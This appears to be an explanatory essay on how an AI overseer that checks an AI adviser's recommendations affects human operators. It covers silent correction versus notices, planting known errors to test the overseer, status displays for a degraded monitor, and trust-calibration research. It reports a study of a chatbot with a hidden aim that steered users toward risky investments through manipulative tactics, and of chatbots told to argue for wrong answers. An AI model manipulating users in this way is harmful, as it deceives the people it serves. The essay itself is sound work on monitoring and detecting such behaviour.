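Suppose an update to the adviser introduces new kinds of mistakes, and overseer A now repairs 50% of bad recommendations instead of 90%. It misses 25 errors in every 1,000 recommendations, up from 5. Because it repairs fewer errors, it also sends 44 notices instead of 64, and the operator may conclude that the adviser has improved.

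The table compares this with a real improvement in the adviser that would produce the same number of notices. The figures in the middle column are rounded.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Before the change | Adviser improves | Overseer A gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations from the adviser | 50 | 27 | 50 |
| Bad recommendations repaired | 45 | 24 | 25 |
| Bad recommendations missed | 5 | 3 | 25 |
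| Sound recommendations spoiled | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Notices | 64 | 44 | 44 |
| Share of alterations that are right | 70% | 56% | 57% |
| Errors that reach the operator | 24 | 22 | 44 |

The last two columns have the same number of notices, but twice as many errors reach the operator when the overseer is failing. The difference shows up in the 956 recommendations that the overseer left alone. A random sample of 100 of these would contain two or three bad ones if the overseer is failing, and probably none if the adviser has improved. Reading every alteration would not reveal the difference, because the share of correct alterations is almost the same in both cases.

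Operators who have learned to trust unmarked advice are in the worst position. About 2.6% of it is now bad, five times as much as before. If they have stopped checking it altogether, they miss all 44 errors. That is worse than having no overseer if operators working alone would have caught more than 6 of the original 50 errors, or 12%. When the overseer was working properly, that threshold was 52%.

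Silent correction spares operators a misleading count but also gives them no warning. Someone has to measure the overseer's performance directly, whether or not operators receive notices.

### Publishing the overseer's mistakes

An employer could remind operators of the overseer's limits by publishing the errors it missed. Research suggests the reminder would work better if operators encountered such errors in practice instead of reading about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated system that detected and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while others only heard that it might fail.

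Participants who had seen the system miss faults relied less on its alarms and later overlooked fewer of the faults it failed to report. But they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Practice with missed errors may therefore do little to help operators recognize false alterations, which would require separate practice.

Skitka's crew experiment had the opposite pattern. Explaining the two kinds of mistake to participants reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of 6 with ordinary training to 2.59, but did not help them notice unannounced events. Telling participants they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen.

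These results suggest using both methods. An employer could explain how the overseer goes wrong and then have operators practice in a simulator on real examples of its missed errors and false alterations. A monthly list of mistakes would be cheaper, but there is less reason to expect it to change how carefully operators check.

### Showing when the overseer is off or degraded

Like stability control in cars, an overseer needs a status display that shows when it is off or faulty. Such a display is easy to build, but detecting and showing a loss of accuracy is much harder. The software may run normally while missing half of the adviser's errors, and a green light would then reassure operators when they most needed to check the advice themselves. To be useful, the display has to depend on a recent test of which errors the overseer catches.

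### Planting known errors

Engineers can run such a test by giving the overseer bad recommendations they wrote themselves. If they gave it 20 each week, overseer A would catch about 18 when working normally and about 10 if its detection had fallen to 50%. If the engineers switched the status display to "degraded" whenever it caught 14 or fewer, they would wrongly flag a normal overseer about 1% of the time and miss the failing one about 2% of the time.

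The planted errors have to resemble the adviser's current mistakes. If an update makes the adviser confuse two similar drugs, a test made up of misplaced decimal points won't show whether the overseer catches that mistake. Engineers could draw new test cases from errors that operators reported or that reviewers found in unaltered advice. Operators don't have to see any of these tests, because the engineers can discard the planted recommendations once the overseer has handled them.

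Employers can also test operators by planting errors after the overseer has done its work. Airport X-ray software similarly adds fake images of weapons and other threats to scans of bags, so that screeners see threats more often and get better at finding the very rare real ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in the output of AI agents, and treats a missed error as direct evidence that the person's judgment has weakened.

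Planting errors would address two of the causes described above. With overseer B, only 7 errors in 1,000 recommendations reach the operator, so planting 10 would more than double the number to find. Planted errors would also let an employer give operators individual feedback. Expecting such feedback restored people's checking in the simulated chemical plant, but an employer can rarely give it on real errors, because nobody knows about most of them at the time.

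Planting errors in live advice is riskier than adding a fake knife to an X-ray image. A doctor who misses a planted error may prescribe the wrong dose, so the software would have to stop the order before it reached the pharmacy and tell the doctor at once that it was a test. In a grid control room, an operator might act on the advice by making a phone call, which software could not reliably stop. Tests for grid operators therefore belong in a simulator, even though people may be more alert there than on an ordinary night shift.

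## What notices and silence do to trust in the adviser

Operators judge an adviser by the advice they see, and an overseer changes what they see. If it corrects mistakes silently, operators may think the adviser is more accurate than it is. Notices reveal the mistakes, but operators may ignore the notices, or may lose so much trust in the adviser that they start rejecting good advice.

### How silent correction distorts the record

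In the invented example, the adviser makes 50 errors in every 1,000 recommendations. When overseer B corrects silently, operators see only 7 errors, so the adviser looks about seven times more reliable than it is. Even an operator who checks every recommendation and remembers every mistake will get this impression, because the corrected errors never appear on screen.

The errors that reach the doctor are also a poor guide to the adviser's weaknesses. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors concern children's doses and the overseer corrects all 30. The doctor could use the adviser for years without learning that it is bad at children's doses. The overseer, not the adviser, introduced 2 of the 7 errors that the doctor does see.

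A poor overseer can instead make the adviser look worse than it is. Overseer A introduces 19 of the 24 errors that reach the operator. After the adviser improves to 10 errors in 1,000, the operator still receives about 21. The employer might then replace a good adviser because of the overseer's mistakes.

None of this matters much while the two systems always work together. The operator then needs to know only the pair's error rate, which is 7 in 1,000 with overseer B. An operator who had the adviser's own error rate in mind would make unnecessary checks.

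The false impression becomes dangerous when the adviser works alone. If overseer B goes offline, an operator who expects fewer than one error in the next 100 recommendations will get about five. The operator may be slow to notice, because the first 20 recommendations have a 36% chance of containing no errors. A status display can show that the overseer is off, but an operator who thinks the adviser is nearly perfect has little reason to worry.

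The same problem arises when people use the adviser somewhere else. A doctor might move to a clinic that has the same adviser but no overseer, or recommend the adviser to a colleague there. Managers who hear from their staff that the adviser rarely makes mistakes might even stop paying for the overseer.

### Learning from correct answers

Notices can correct the false impression only if people rely less on an adviser once they learn about its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chatbots. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with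 the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants adopted its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Adopted its fifth answer, correct answers shown | Adopted its fifth answer, correct answers not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
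| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

In a third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not. This time the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. Among those who had conversations and saw the correct answers, 67% gave in to a chatbot that had always been right, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

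These results suggest that operators won't discover an adviser's weaknesses just by using it. Silent correction makes those weaknesses even harder to discover, because it replaces the adviser's wrong answers with the overseer's right ones. A notice gives the operator some of the missing information.

But the lesson from a notice would probably be weaker. The students had already committed to an answer when they learned that the chatbot had misled them, while an operator reads about a mistake that the overseer has already fixed. The experiments also compared chatbots that were always right with chatbots that were always wrong. Operators would have to adjust to a much smaller difference, such as 7 errors in 1,000 versus 50. In the first experiment, even the gap between the chatbot that was always right and the one that was right half the time was not statistically significant on this measure.

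Jones and colleagues also found that people generally trusted the chatbot from the start and lost trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. When they were not shown the correct answers, their reliance on it showed no consistent change from one conversation to the next. A silent overseer may therefore preserve the trust operators had on their first day, before the adviser had earned it.

Describing an adviser's limits in advance seems to have little effect. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change its assessment a lot. This disclosure had small and inconsistent effects on the ratings. The researchers also found no evidence that trust came closer to the system's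 performance over the 15 cases. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so this fits the chatbot results.

The study is only weak evidence that operators learn more from the cases they see than from what their employer tells them. The set of 15 cases that people happened to get accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the system's performance, compared with about 3% for the information they received beforehand. But the researchers mostly measured performance on those same cases, so the match would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the information for 5.4%.

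### The cost of a visible correction

When people watch one party correct another, they may think less of the one who made the mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students planning courses with a human counselor. In half the versions, the counselor overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the version, an AI assistant flagged the mistake automatically, the counselor asked the assistant to check, or the counselor found the mistake in a rule book. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

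The mistake lowered people's trust in the counselor and their willingness to use the counselor again. The AI assistant gained no trust by catching it. How the mistake became known made no significant difference.

In the versions without a mistake, the students saw roughly what they would have seen if the AI had corrected the counselor silently. So the experiment suggests that silence protects the adviser's reputation, and notices damage it without improving the overseer's. Some loss of trust was reasonable, because the counselor had missed something. The students' reluctance to come back is harder to justify in the versions with an AI assistant, since the assistant would presumably catch the next mistake too.

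The comparison with an AI adviser is loose because people may hold a human counselor responsible in a way they wouldn't hold software. The AI was also right every time it stepped in, and each person saw only one schedule. With 157 people across six versions, the study could easily have missed a small gain in trust for the AI.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested notices about an AI adviser. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward risky investments. Of these people, 238 saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. They then saw a tag on each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and could open the reply to see the suspicious phrase and an explanation.

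People who saw the notices moved an average of 3.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief that the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't see them. They also had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions, at 3.51 out of 7 compared with 5.02.

The notices also lowered people's intention to act on the advice, but by less than they lowered opinions of the chatbot. Ratings of its ethics fell by 0.85 standard deviations and of its reliability by 0.78, while intended reliance fell by 0.52. Smith and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, but it fits Lee and See's (2004) observation in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. Similarly, students in the second chatbot experiment rated the always-right chatbot as making fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, but followed both equally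 often.

An employer therefore shouldn't conclude from a survey that notices have made operators more careful. Operators may say they distrust the adviser and still accept nearly everything it recommends. It would be better to measure how often they reject bad advice in a simulator.

### Warnings that people ignore

The notices in the manipulation experiment pointed to particular replies, but a general warning may have almost no effect. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) studied 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden observer sometimes made its answers worse. Software estimated each person's trust, mainly from whether they accepted the answers, and displayed the result next to an estimate of how trustworthy the chatbot was.

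The estimate of the person's trust did not change after 16 of the 25 occasions when the observer made the chatbot worse. When the software classified someone as trusting the chatbot too much, it displayed a warning to verify the output because the system could make mistakes. Shown alone, this warning left the trust estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions.

Correcting an answer had more effect, but estimated trust rose after five of nine corrections and fell after three. Ding and colleagues suggest that a correction can lower trust when it reveals a flaw the person had not noticed. An operator might likewise read a notice as a sign that the adviser is unreliable or that someone is looking after it.

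The study was small, had no comparison group and was not designed to show what caused the changes. Participants may also have had good reason to ignore the chatbot's displayed score. It started at 92.5%, the language model's result on a general benchmark, which had little to do with their legal and financial tasks. Still, an employer shouldn't expect a permanent notice such as "AI can make mistakes" to undo the false impression that silent correction creates.

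### Rejecting an adviser that is usually right

Notices can also reduce trust in the adviser too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which more than 2,300 people predicted how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. The human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% more for the airline passengers.

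Even so, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, apparently because they had seen it make mistakes. Seeing a person's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce their willingness to choose that person. Most participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Among them, the drop in willingness to choose the model was still statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. The researchers called this reluctance algorithm aversion. They repeated the airline study with 1,036 people because some earlier, similar studies had produced weaker results, and they found the same effect.

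With overseer B, an operator sees 7 errors if corrections are silent and 47 notices if they are announced. The corrected advice is equally good in both cases, but an operator who gets notices has many more reminders that the adviser makes mistakes.

If those reminders led operators to set aside advice and decide alone, they could add more errors than the notices prevent. Suppose operators working alone make 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. In the earlier estimate, notices prevented at most 9.5 errors with overseer A and one with overseer B. Setting aside about 11% of all recommendations at random would cancel the benefit with overseer A, and about 1% would cancel it with overseer B.

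Later research makes this outcome look less likely. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, so not everyone starts out distrusting algorithms. The fourth chatbot experiment compared chatbots with human persuaders and showed everyone the correct answers. Its results also suggest that people may rate an AI system lower for its mistakes without abandoning it.

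| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Adopted a chatbot's fifth answer | Adopted a person's fifth answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

A mixed record reduced participants' reliance on chatbots much more than their reliance on people, as algorithm aversion would predict. But participants still followed a chatbot that was right half the time at least as often as a person with the same record.

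Some control over the result may also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. Nobody has tested this with altered advice, but an operator who can adjust a recommended dose might be more likely to keep using the adviser after a series of notices than one who can only accept or reject the dose.

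Explaining why an adviser might err can keep people from distrusting it too much after a mistake, but it can also lead them to trust it too much. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when the aid didn't deserve that trust.

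For example, a doctor might learn from a notice that the adviser had confused pounds with kilograms. The doctor, who would otherwise have dismissed the adviser altogether, now knows to check patients' weights. But the doctor may assume that this is the adviser's only fault, when most of its errors have other causes.

### When the overseer is the one in error

The feedback in the chatbot experiments was always the true answer, but a notice shows only that the overseer disagreed with the adviser, and the overseer may be wrong. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by having the chatbot plan its tactics before it wrote each reply and basing the notices on that plan. Most overseers will have no such plan to consult. When Smith and colleagues had another language model detect the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with the human judges, and the two human judges agreed only moderately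 with each other.

An operator who treats every notice as a sign that the adviser made a mistake will misjudge the adviser, though in a different way from an operator who is never told about alterations.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer A after the adviser improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the adviser makes | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the operator meets if corrections are silent | 24 | 7 | 21 |
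| Notices the operator gets if they are not | 64 | 47 | 29 |

With overseer B, the number of notices is close to the adviser's true number of errors. With overseer A, it is somewhat too high, and after the adviser improves, it is almost three times the true number. The two numbers match exactly only when the overseer's false alterations happen to equal its missed errors.

Someone who knows how often the overseer is wrong can calculate the adviser's true error rate from the share of recommendations that the overseer alters. If *n* is that share, *r* the share of bad advice that the overseer repairs and *f* the share of sound advice that it spoils, the error rate is (*n* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). For overseer A, this is (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 5%. After the adviser improves, the same formula gives 1%.

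Nobody can apply this correction to a single notice. An operator who reads one of overseer A's notices knows at most that there is a 30% chance the adviser was right. The formula also misleads if its inputs are out of date, because a decline in the overseer then looks like an improvement in the adviser. Reviewers therefore need to keep testing the overseer.

Another remedy is to give operators feedback on alterations after a person has checked them. A pharmacist could review Monday's alterations and send the doctor a short list on Tuesday showing which ones corrected an error by the adviser and which were the overseer's mistakes. This feedback would arrive later than an automatic notice, but it would be closer to the correct answers in the chatbot experiments.

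### Single notices compared with running error rates

An employer could also give operators a regularly updated error rate for the adviser, which would put the mistakes in proportion. Forty-seven notices may feel like a lot to someone who remembers each of them, but they concern fewer than 5% of recommendations. Reviewers can also correct the rate for the overseer's own mistakes before operators see it.

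An overall error rate can hide the differences an operator most needs to know about. If 50 of an adviser's 1,000 recommendations are bad, its overall error rate is 5%. But if 100 of those recommendations concern children's doses and 30 of them are bad, the adviser is wrong 30% of the time for children and about 2% of the time for adults. A single notice about a child's dose would be more useful to a pediatrician than the overall rate, and separate rates for children and adults would be better still.

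Rates also take a lot of data to estimate. An adviser with a true error rate of 5% could make from 1 to 10 errors in 100 recommendations, so a daily figure might vary widely by chance. Over 1,000 recommendations, it would usually make between about 37 and 63 errors. That is steady enough to reveal a doubling of the error rate, but a sudden failure could do harm long before the figure changed. Individual notices would reveal such a failure sooner if the overseer caught the new errors.

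Operators may not look at a running display. Before their main experiment, Smith and colleagues tried out a panel beside the conversation that kept running counts of flagged messages and listed every tactic. The 12 people who tested it rarely used it and said the amount of information was overwhelming. They found a condensed summary at the end easier to understand, and the researchers replaced the panel with a version of that summary that people could open when they wanted. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants could see a running score, but their trust often stayed the same when the score fell.

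By contrast, correct answers to particular questions changed how far people relied on a chatbot. This suggests operators may learn more from specific cases than from a number on a screen. But no study described here compared the two directly, and the tasks were very different. A short monthly summary could give the error rate for each type of advice, with two or three confirmed mistakes as examples.

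The summary should give separate error rates for the adviser alone and for the advice operators receive. With overseer B, these are 50 and 7 errors in 1,000. An operator who knew only the higher figure might reject good advice, and one who knew only the lower figure would be unprepared if the overseer failed. The higher figure is most useful when the overseer stops working, so the status display could show it then: "Overseer off. About 1 in 20 recommendations is wrong, most often children's doses."
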